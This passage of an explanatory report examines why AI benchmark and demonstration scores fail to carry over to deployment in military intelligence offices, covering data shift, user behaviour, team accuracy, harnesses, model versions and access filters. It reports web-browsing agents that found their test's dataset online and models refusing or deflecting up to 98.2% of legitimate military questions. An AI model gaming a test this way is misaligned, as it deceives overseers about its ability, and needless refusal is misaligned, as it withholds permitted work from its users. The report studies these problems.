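Manson's figures come from her reporting, not from a published test, and an "accuracy" of 30% could mean either the share of objects found or the share of detections that were correct. The direction of the change is still credible because it fits both the training data and the recovery after retraining. These failures also occurred in moves from one military setting to another, so a good result on a classified network in one region can become as unreliable as an unclassified demonstration once the sources change again.

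Manson says the problem persists. Since 2023 the military has gathered many images of Chinese vessels, and officials have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy remains below what officials want, and on a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. Public statements about progress don't always address accuracy. A speaker in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reported an 80% improvement in latency (the delay before a result appears) over one year at the unclassified level, but a faster system may still fail to recognise a tank in the snow.

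### Public and private benchmarks

Researchers have made a more systematic comparison in software engineering by testing the same models on public and private code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 programming problems. In each, a model receives an existing codebase and a description of a change to write. Its solution counts as correct if it passes tests of the new feature without breaking what already worked.

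Of these problems, 731 come from public code and 276 from private code that the company Scale AI obtained from startups. Deng and colleagues prepared both sets by the same general method, adding detailed requirements and checking the tests by hand. They chose public projects whose licences legally discourage model developers from training on the code but don't prevent it. The startups' code was never public, so a model is much less likely to have been trained on it.

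Six models have comparable scores on both sets:

| Model | Public code | Private code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model did worse on private code. This may be partly because the models had memorized some of the public code, but the startups' projects may also be harder. Scale holds back another 858 problems from different public projects and has published no scores on them. Those scores would help separate the effect of a new codebase from the effect of a private one.

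Test conditions can affect scores more than the switch from public to private code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public set with a $2 cost limit and 42.7% without it. Comparing the 42.7% with its 9.1% on private code gives a fall of almost 34 points, most of which comes from the spending limit. Task wording also made a large difference. GPT-5 (high) scored 25.9% on the public problems with the added requirements and 8.4% on the same problems without them, partly because the tests rejected reasonable solutions that didn't match unstated details.

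Newer models score far higher, but a gap remains between public and private scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, at 61.5%. It scores 51.5% on the private set, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the software vendor Morph that collects the results. Morph also notes that several of the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, appear on neither of Scale's leaderboards. Muse Spark 1.1's ten-point drop is proportionally smaller than GPT-5 (high)'s, but one model's result is weak evidence that the gap is closing.

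In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found faults in 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers found them in 249 (34.1%). Some tests reject good solutions because they require details that the task never mentions, and others are so loose that incomplete work passes. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

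By then, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count of faults, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Loose tests could explain some of those passes. A model might also match an unstated detail by luck, or because it had seen the original solution. The audit didn't cover the private set, and if the rate of faults is different there, the measured gap partly reflects the quality of the tests. Scale released a checked public set of 642 tasks in September, according to Morph.

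The gaps are much larger for database queries, but harder to interpret. The task is to turn a question in plain language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On BIRD, a popular benchmark built from public databases, GPT-4o gets about 82% of queries right. Chen and colleagues built BEAVER from three private data warehouses, with 812 tables and 9,128 question-query pairs. The best systems they tested, which used the newer GPT-5.2, got 10.8% right.

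BEAVER differs from BIRD in much more than privacy. Its databases have about 102 tables on average, against fewer than seven in BIRD, and its queries are more than eight times as long. Chen and colleagues also generated many of BEAVER's queries by recombining parts of real ones, and they made some of these deliberately complex. Experts checked the generated queries but didn't write them as part of their work, so the 10.8% isn't the accuracy that staff at those organisations would see in everyday use.

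Chen and colleagues then gave the systems hints that identified the right tables and columns, explained local codes, and broke the question into steps, which raised accuracy to 30.1%. Missing local knowledge therefore matters a great deal, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the help with planning. Roughly 70% of the queries still failed with every hint, which suggests that the difficulty of the queries accounts for much of the gap with BIRD.

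Past queries are another way to supply local knowledge. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 BEAVER questions, giving it old queries, short reference cards distilled from them, or both. The queries and the cards did about equally well, and the combination scored highest, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. An office with a good archive of its analysts' past work might try this, with modest expectations.

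Spider 2.0 is sometimes cited alongside BEAVER as evidence of how models perform on company data. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) quotes scores of 17–21% on it for leading models, against 91% on the original Spider. These are early results, and newer systems may do better. According to Chen and colleagues, recent benchmarks of this kind, including Spider 2.0, still rely on public databases, on queries adapted from tutorials and forums, or on both. If so, scores can fall by 70 points or more without any private data. An office that sees a low score on private material shouldn't assume that secrecy is the cause, because hard questions and unfamiliar codes need different remedies.

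### When the ranking survives

Scores often fall in a fairly orderly way when the source of the text changes. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested systems that had learned from Wikipedia articles to answer questions about a supplied passage. On new questions about Wikipedia, the researchers found no sign that years of reusing the old test had inflated the scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The systems' scores dropped by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people's scores dropped little or not at all. Results from a demonstration on news might therefore carry over well to official reports but badly to informal messages.

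Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied the order of models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared many image classifiers on familiar and shifted data, including satellite images, and found that a model's accuracy on one usually predicted its accuracy on the other. If each accuracy is converted with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, the models lie close to a straight line:

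Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If *b* is 1 and *a* is −1, a model with 98% accuracy on the old data gets 84% on the new data, and one with 84% gets 50%. The better model's lead grows from 14 points to 34. Nobody can calculate *a* and *b* from the old scores alone, so someone has to test at least a few models on the new data to find the line.

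The pattern has exceptions. Miller, Taori and colleagues found only a weak relationship between performance on familiar and shifted data for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2022) reported real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. This can happen when a model gains accuracy from clues that work only in the original setting. For example, a model that remembers more public facts may score higher in a demonstration on public documents but lose that advantage on private ones.

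The SWE-Bench Pro results fall between these cases. Among the six models in the table, 12 of the 15 pairs keep the same order on private code, but Claude Opus 4.1 moves from third place to first. Its lead over GPT-5 (high) on private code is 2.1 points, or about six tasks out of 276, which could easily be chance. The order seems fairly reliable for models with very different scores, but not for the leaders.

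An office choosing between tools can therefore use public results to drop the weakest candidates, if they all ran under the same conditions. It shouldn't pick a winner from a difference of two or three points. After the documents-removed check, it should compare the candidates on the questions that resemble its own work. A rival that scored 89% in the invented demonstration but 80% on field messages would look better for this office than the tool that scored 92% and 60%, though 20 field-message questions are too few to be sure. The "accuracy on the line" studies compared models that did the whole task themselves, so the office has less reason to expect candidates that use different search programs to keep the same order in a larger collection.

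## How a change of users changes performance

In the hypothetical demonstration, the company's engineers asked every question. If the office's analysts used the same tool on the same documents, its score could still change, because users choose what to give the tool and what to do with its answers.

### Questions and context

An engineer who knows how the tool searches will write a question that suits it, such as "Which vehicles did observers report near the northern bridge on 3 March?" An analyst who has followed the bridge for a year may type "anything new at the bridge?" A colleague would know which bridge she meant and what she had already read, but the tool has that information only if she includes it.

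Engineers also tend to write their questions from the documents, so the collection contains an answer to each one. Analysts often ask about things the documents don't cover. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI search tool for military analysts with two trick questions of this kind. One was which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, and the right answer was "none". The tool got both wrong, because a language model can always find some passage that might answer the question.

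Users also differ in how much time they have. An engineer preparing a demonstration can rephrase a question until the answer improves, while an analyst with a briefing in ten minutes may have to take the first answer.

Training and changes to the tool can both narrow the gap between engineers and analysts. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), an Army account of AI use in its V Corps, quotes Maj. Jeffrey Wilson as saying that AI systems need inputs, instructions and definitions that reflect how a unit works. Wilson would rather reduce the complexity that users face than make every soldier an AI expert. The invented tool could, for example, offer separate boxes for the place and the dates. The article gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much such changes help.

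Analysts have a large advantage over engineers because they know the subject. An analyst may see at once that an answer places a battalion in a town it left last month, while an engineer would miss the error. Analysts must also constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced and how reliable it is, as Pfaff (2026) writes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*. So even if the tool gives analysts worse answers than it gave the engineers, the analysts might still end up with better ones.

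### Team accuracy

A short formula separates these two effects. Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are right after a person has used and checked the system's output. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its right answers that the user spoils, and *d* the share of its errors that the user corrects. Then:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first term counts the right answers that the user keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers that the user corrects. The table applies the formula to the invented tool, first at its overall accuracy of 92% and then at its accuracy of 60% on field messages. The values of *c* and *d* are made up.

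| System's accuracy (*a*) | Right answers spoiled (*c*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Team accuracy | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 75% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 92% | 0% | 30% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 92% | 5% | 75% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 0% | 75% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 72.0% | 28.0% |

The model is the same in the first two rows, but final errors rise from 2% to 5.6% only because the second group of users catches fewer mistakes.

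The third row shows that spoiled answers can do even more damage. A tool that is right 92% of the time gives users 11.5 times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct. Users who correct 75% of its errors but spoil more than about 6.5% of its right answers will do worse than the tool alone.

The choice of users matters much more on field messages, because the gap between careful and careless checkers grows from 3.6 points when the tool is 92% accurate to 18 points when it is 60% accurate. Most of the office's questions concern field messages, so it has more reason than the company to care who checks the answers. But the office's use claim is that the tool will get at least 85% of answers right before anyone corrects them, so careful checking can't make up for a tool that falls short of that.

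The formula's value for *a* has to come from questions that the intended users ask, because a vague question can produce a wrong answer that a precise one would have avoided. *d* counts only errors that users replace with right answers. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that a person goes along with. With only two possible answers, this share equals 1 − *d*. With more than two, a user can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so *d* will be lower than 1 minus the over-reliance share.

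An office needs to know which of *a*, *c* and *d* is too low, because the remedies differ. It might raise *a* by teaching analysts to ask fuller questions, or *d* by giving them more time to check. It may also be unclear whether a demonstration score describes the system or the team, as in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment.

### How users lose right answers

The clearest evidence that users can undo a model's good performance comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study led from the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios in which a person falls ill at home. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

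Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

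The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

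When people described the scenarios in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the users' conversations with the models and found that in 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say. The users therefore lowered *a* in the formula.

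Users then dropped many of the right suggestions they received. If the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases and users named one in fewer than 34.5%, users dropped about half of the right suggestions, or more if they thought of some relevant conditions themselves. Choosing between suggestions was hard because the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% were right. Users' final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7%.

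A vendor without access to analysts might offer to simulate them with another language model. The Oxford researchers tried this with patients, using GPT-4o to play them. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their results on a given scenario did not predict how well people would do at naming conditions, and only weakly predicted how well people would do at choosing care.

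This is strong evidence that a model's score alone can't stand in for the score of people who use it. But an intelligence office can't get its own values of *c* and *d* from this study. The participants were members of the public, untrained in the task, who faced invented illnesses with nothing at stake. Trained analysts know which details of a report matter, and can often tell which of two suggestions is more plausible. The study also used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions when a user leaves something out, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher model scores will bring better results for users.

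### When an answer is easy to check

Scarlet Dragon, an Army exercise in 2021, produced the opposite result. Units used satellite images to find targets for simulated strikes. Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on AI-enabled targeting, described a recent test in remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The AI alone reached 44% precision, meaning it correctly identified 44% of the objects it flagged. People alone reached about 85%. When people used the AI to decide where to look, they exceeded 95%, and the work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

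A model that was wrong more than half the time therefore helped people do better than they did alone, while the models in the Oxford study, which were right 95% of the time, did not. The most likely reason is that the first model's users could check its output more easily. An image analyst who receives a flagged location can look at the picture and see whether a vehicle is there. She no longer has to search 700 square kilometres, so she has more time for each candidate. The Oxford participants had to describe the problem themselves and then choose between diagnoses they had no good way to check.

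Suppose the AI flags 100 objects as vehicles and 44 of them are. If people keep all 44, they must throw out about 54 of the 56 false detections to reach 95% precision. That is plausible for trained analysts looking at clear images. But throwing out false detections doesn't find the vehicles the AI missed, and precision doesn't count those. If the AI missed half the vehicles and people checked only the objects it flagged, they could reach 95% precision and still miss half the vehicles.

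O'Callaghan's figures also come from an official's summary, which omits the number of images and the scoring rules. He described the final figure as exceeding 95% "in our capabilities to identify what to look for", which may not refer to precision. The exercise is reasonable evidence that people and a weak model can do well together on a visual search, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

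The invented tool falls somewhere between the two cases. If it shows the passage behind each answer, an analyst can quickly check whether the time in the message is 06:30 or 16:30. But if the search missed a later message that changes the answer, she will see no sign of it on her screen. She would probably correct most misreadings and few omissions, so her overall *d* depends on which kind of error the tool makes more often.

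### Trust and over-reliance

Users also have to decide whether to check an answer. They may rely too heavily on automated advice (automation bias) or reject it in favour of their own judgment (algorithm aversion), and either can do harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

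Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

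In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would follow its advice, and these figures are better to compare with *d* in the formula.

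The experiment also recorded rejection of correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this probably overstates distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice. If it did, it includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

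Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing than when they heard that testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way in both cases. The cadets' response is sensible if the testing is relevant. But an office that tells its analysts a tool scored 92% may make them check field messages less carefully, even though the tool got 40% of the questions about those messages wrong.

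High accuracy can also make people complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So an office can't assume *d* will stay the same when the model improves. Suppose a new version of the invented tool raises *a* from 92% to 95%, but analysts now correct only 30% of errors instead of 75%. Team accuracy falls from 98% to 96.5%.

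The cadets over-relied on the AI less often than the public did, which is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, though the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets who identify aircraft for a few minutes may behave differently from analysts who have used the same tool every day for months.

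Explanations don't reliably fix the problem either. *From Text to Trust* reports an experiment in which people received a language model's analysis alongside an AI recommendation. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how appropriately they relied on the AI, whether it arrived piece by piece or all at once.

### Professionals and analysts

Studies of professionals give mixed results, even though professional knowledge should help people catch errors. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic problems. Physicians who used a language model did not reason significantly better than those who used their usual resources, although the model did well on its own.

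*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined financial analysts after an AI platform from the data company FactSet became available. Their AI-assisted reports became less accurate. A machine-learning model that made its own forecasts showed no significant decline, so the study attributes the problem to how the analysts processed the information rather than to the information itself. The platform may have given them more material than they could attend to. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the machine-learning model may have benefited from information that wasn't available at the time of the forecasts.

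The experiment by Nitzl and colleagues is closer to the invented office's case. At the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, 29 active-duty soldiers on a master's course in intelligence answered questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. They had 30 minutes and 50 public news articles in several languages. Fourteen could use AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored the soldiers' answers against those of seven experienced military analysts, who took nearly four hours on average.

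The soldiers with AI scored more than six and a half points higher overall, and their probability estimates for various events were closer to the experts'. The gain came mainly from factual questions, such as how many people were injured. On questions that needed a longer argument or had less clear answers, the two groups did not differ significantly. Some of the benefit may have come from speed, since both groups ran short of time and the group without AI got through fewer articles.

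An office could reasonably expect a similar tool to help junior analysts find facts under a deadline. It has less reason to expect help with conflicting field messages. The students' results don't show how experienced analysts would perform with the tool. Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to see even more value in it, but they didn't test this. Those analysts might gain less because they already know where to look, or more because they catch errors that students miss.

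### Describing the users a study covers

A result from "users" or "analysts" is hard to reuse without knowing who they were. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends that researchers define their population by at least subject expertise and AI literacy. Researchers should measure both before assigning participants to groups, because knowledge gained during the study could otherwise distort the comparison. They should also report how participants differ from the population they were meant to represent.

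In the invented demonstration, the engineers had high AI literacy but knew little about the office's subject. The analysts may be the reverse. Calling both groups "experienced users" would hide the most important difference between them.

The guidelines also include a sentence pattern for stating a result. It covers the population and task, the AI access people received, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison, and the period, and it ends by saying that any wider claim needs more evidence. For the Munich experiment, such a sentence might begin, "Among soldiers on an intelligence master's course answering questions about 50 news articles in 30 minutes, access to the AI functions raised scores compared with keyword search." This wording makes it clear that the result doesn't cover experienced analysts with a week to write a report.

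Before it has any results, an office can use the same pattern to specify whose performance it needs to know about. It might write "analysts with at least a year on the subject, after a two-hour course on the tool, answering their own questions during a normal shift". If a vendor's study used retired analysts who volunteered and had a week of training, the office can see which differences to ask about. For example, volunteers may be keener on the tool than the analysts who will have to use it.

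*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average can hide harm to a subgroup. For example, a tool might help new analysts but slow down senior ones. Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times as many people as testing for an overall effect, and few offices have that many analysts. A small office may therefore have to report its mix of junior and senior analysts without knowing whether the tool affects them differently. The guidelines are also new, and the paper says that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research.

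## How the installed system differs from the one demonstrated

The hypothetical tool might not score 92% on the office's network, even if the same engineers asked the same 400 questions about the same public documents. Moving the tool to a classified network can change its model version, tools, instructions, search index or filters without changing the product's name.

Much of the evidence that such changes matter comes from AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of agents' test runs. They conclude that small changes to the prompt, the surrounding software or the computing budget can overturn a reported result. They collected examples to support their case for reading logs, so the paper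 doesn't show how often a small change has a large effect.

### Versions and compressed weights

Anthropic sells a commercial model, Claude, and has built separate models for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that only people who work in classified environments can use them. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), the company tailored them to better handle classified material, defence and intelligence documents, dialects and cybersecurity data. An office that saw commercial Claude demonstrated and then installed Claude Gov would get a different model, and perhaps a better one for its field messages, though neither source gives accuracy figures.

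The version on a classified network may also be older than the one in the demonstration, because each release has to pass a security review first. An older version will usually do worse, though not on every question, and prompts written for one version may work poorly with another. If the two versions differ, the company can run its 400 questions on both.

Even two copies of the same version can differ, because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be stored with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits. On a network with few suitable computers, this compression may be the only way to run a large model.

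Compression rounds the model's weights, which can correct a wrong answer but is more likely to introduce an error. The loss depends on the model, the compression method and the task, so a figure for another model is a poor guide. The average loss can also be small when the loss on one type of document is large. Suppose a compressed copy of the invented tool gains four correct answers on news and loses six on field messages. Its total falls only from 368 to 366, but its accuracy on field messages falls from 60% to 30%. The company can check for such losses on its own computers, with public documents, if it knows which compressed copy the office will receive.

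### Missing tools and programming access

A demonstration may let the model search the web, which is impossible on an air-gapped network. Web search can supply facts that the documents lack, so removing it will usually lower the score. But some of the lost points may not have reflected the tool's ability to read documents. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that found the dataset for the test they were taking online. Occasionally the score may rise, because the model no longer picks up wrong or outdated pages. To measure the effect, the company can switch off web search and ask its questions again.

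Other tools may be missing, such as a program that runs calculations. In some of the research that Kirgis and colleagues review, errors in using tools account for at least half of failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%. The logs from the demonstration list every tool the model used, and the office's engineers can check that each one works on the classified network.

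Programming access, usually through an application programming interface (API), lets other software send text to a model and receive its answers. The invented tool needs this access because the search program must send passages to the model. If the office could reach the model only through a chat window, analysts would have to paste in the passages by hand. Each answer might be just as accurate, but analysts would get far fewer answers in a day.

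An official who pays for Claude at home estimated in September 2026 that they can do in 20 minutes there what would take four hours on government systems. Speaking anonymously to Vincent, the official explained that GenAI.mil has no API access, does not let them build agents and does not work inside their inbox.

This is one person's account of a twelvefold difference, with no record of the tasks, and it concerns an unclassified platform. Both the models and the access differ, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from each. The restrictions may also vary between users, since a photo caption in the same article describes members of the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build AI agents in July. The account is still a useful warning that staff can have access to a model without many of the functions that made it productive elsewhere.

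### Text limits and computing budget

Every model has a limit on the text it can take in at once, and an office with less computing power may set a lower one. If a tool's search finds ten passages but only the first six fit, the model won't receive an answer that appears only in the eighth. A lower limit can also help slightly by removing irrelevant text. A simple check is to put a distinctive fact at the end of a long document and ask the tool about it.

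Conversations and long tasks can exceed the limit too. OpenAI found an example in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The benchmark's harness, the software that connects the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company's staff kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. The staff were testing their own company's product, and the published result doesn't separate the effects of the two settings.

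ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published both scores on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

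| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is at "high", where the gap is 45 points. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but hardly changed them with the other harness. With the Standard harness, the model even did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. An office therefore can't estimate the effects of a smaller computing budget and different software separately and add them together. It needs a result for the combination it will use.

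The Provider Adapter run did better than the Standard run and cost less at high effort, about $19,000 compared with about $41,000. An office with little computing power might gain more from better software around the model than from more computers.

The invented tool would probably be less sensitive than Astra was in these games. A game takes many moves, each depending on what the model has learned so far, while an analyst's question may need only one search and one answer. The risk grows if analysts ask long strings of follow-up questions or use the tool as an agent. Time limits can then matter too, because a system that would have finished correctly may run out of time and be scored as a failure. The logs should record how long each answer took and whether a limit cut it off.

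Many reports, including some by journalists who follow AI closely, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake, including in TNW's own reporting. An office could make the same error if a vendor compared a new model in its best configuration with the old model as installed on the classified network.

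### Instructions and refusals

Most products add system instructions, text that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually doesn't see. The company might instruct the invented tool always to give its best answer, while the office might tell it to answer only when a document supports what it says. The office's instruction would probably lower the score on the company's 400 questions, since all of them have an answer. It might raise the score on analysts' questions, because the documents don't cover some of them.

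Instructions about when to decline to answer can also conflict with other prompts and reduce accuracy, as they did in tests cited by Kirgis and colleagues. The company can check for this by running its questions with the office's instructions in place.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as those that might help someone build a weapon. An analyst may have a legitimate reason to ask about a missile launcher's range, but a demonstration that mostly covers news might never trigger a refusal. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate questions from veterans of the US Army and special forces. Models refused outright to answer up to 98.2% of the questions and deflected up to 21.3%, replying without properly answering.

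*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, found far fewer refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, or 1.7%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six, or 1.1%. The two studies used different questions, and the veterans wrote theirs to measure refusals. Their 98.2% refusal rate is the highest among 34 models, so it doesn't show how a typical model behaves. Neither study's results can replace a count of refusals on the office's own questions.

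Even rare refusals can matter, because in *ARMOR 2025* they tended to occur mostly on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. A model with an excellent average score could therefore still refuse the questions an officer most needs answered.

A government version of a model may refuse less than the one in the demonstration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, describes a 2025 case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

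Reducing refusals can also change other results. When the veterans' benchmark team altered a military model to refuse less, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 points, but its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. The loss is small compared with the gain, but an accuracy score measured before such a change describes a slightly different system.

Scorers often count refusals as wrong answers, which hides why the tool failed. In the invented demonstration, the tool failed on eight of the 20 questions about field messages. If three of those failures were refusals, it correctly answered 12 of the 17 questions it attempted, or 71%. Different refusal settings might then let it answer some of the other three correctly, even if it read the messages no better. Testers can identify the cause by counting refusals, deflections and wrong answers separately.

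### Two analysts with different access

Suppose two analysts in the invented office ask the tool where a battalion is. A report from Monday places it in a town. A message the office intercepted on Wednesday shows that it has moved to a river crossing, but only the first analyst has access to the message's compartment. The tool searches both documents for her and answers "at the river crossing". For her colleague, a filter hides the message, so the tool answers "in the town".

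The tool read the available documents correctly both times, but whether its second answer counts as right depends on the scoring rule. An experienced analyst would mark it right unless they had seen the intercepted message. Anyone making the use claim therefore has to state whether markers judge answers against everything the office holds or only against what the person asking may see.

A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between such groups. For example, suppose a sample of 200 analysts' questions, marked against everything the office holds, gave these results:

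| Analysts' access | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most compartments | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Few compartments | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| All analysts | 200 | 172 | 86% |

Overall accuracy is 86%, just above the 85% in the office's use claim, but analysts with little access get a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

The design of the filter can widen this gap. Some search programs pick the ten best passages from the whole collection and then remove those the analyst isn't allowed to see. If seven of the ten belong to compartments closed to her, the model receives only three, even though other useful passages may have ranked just below the top ten. A program that filters the collection first can give the model ten passages she is allowed to see. Filtering first could also make the answers to some questions more accurate, because fewer irrelevant passages can outrank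 the right one.

Testers can measure the gap by asking the same questions from accounts with different access and logging the passages each account receives. If they use only an administrator's account, which can retrieve everything, they will probably overstate the accuracy that most analysts get. Graders also need wide access, or they won't notice what the filter left out.

### Faults the developer cannot see

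Developers of commercial services can often watch for faults and fix them for every customer at once, but on a classified network they may see nothing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has no direct view of how the Department of War uses its models. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read them, and the monitoring can't change the model's behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, and that the Pentagon could test models before deployment.

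The classified network's isolation is unlikely to change the model's score on the first day. Over the following months, though, the commercial service may improve while the same faults remain on the classified network. Isolation has one advantage for an office that relies on test results. The developer can't change the model from outside the network, so a local test result remains accurate until someone on the network changes the system.

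The office can test how well repairs work by reporting a harmless fault during a trial and timing the fix. It will need a cleared person who can describe the fault to the developer without revealing classified material. For example, it may be enough to report that the tool confuses times in a certain message format, since the developer can then reproduce the error with an unclassified message in that format.

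### Replacing the model in 2026

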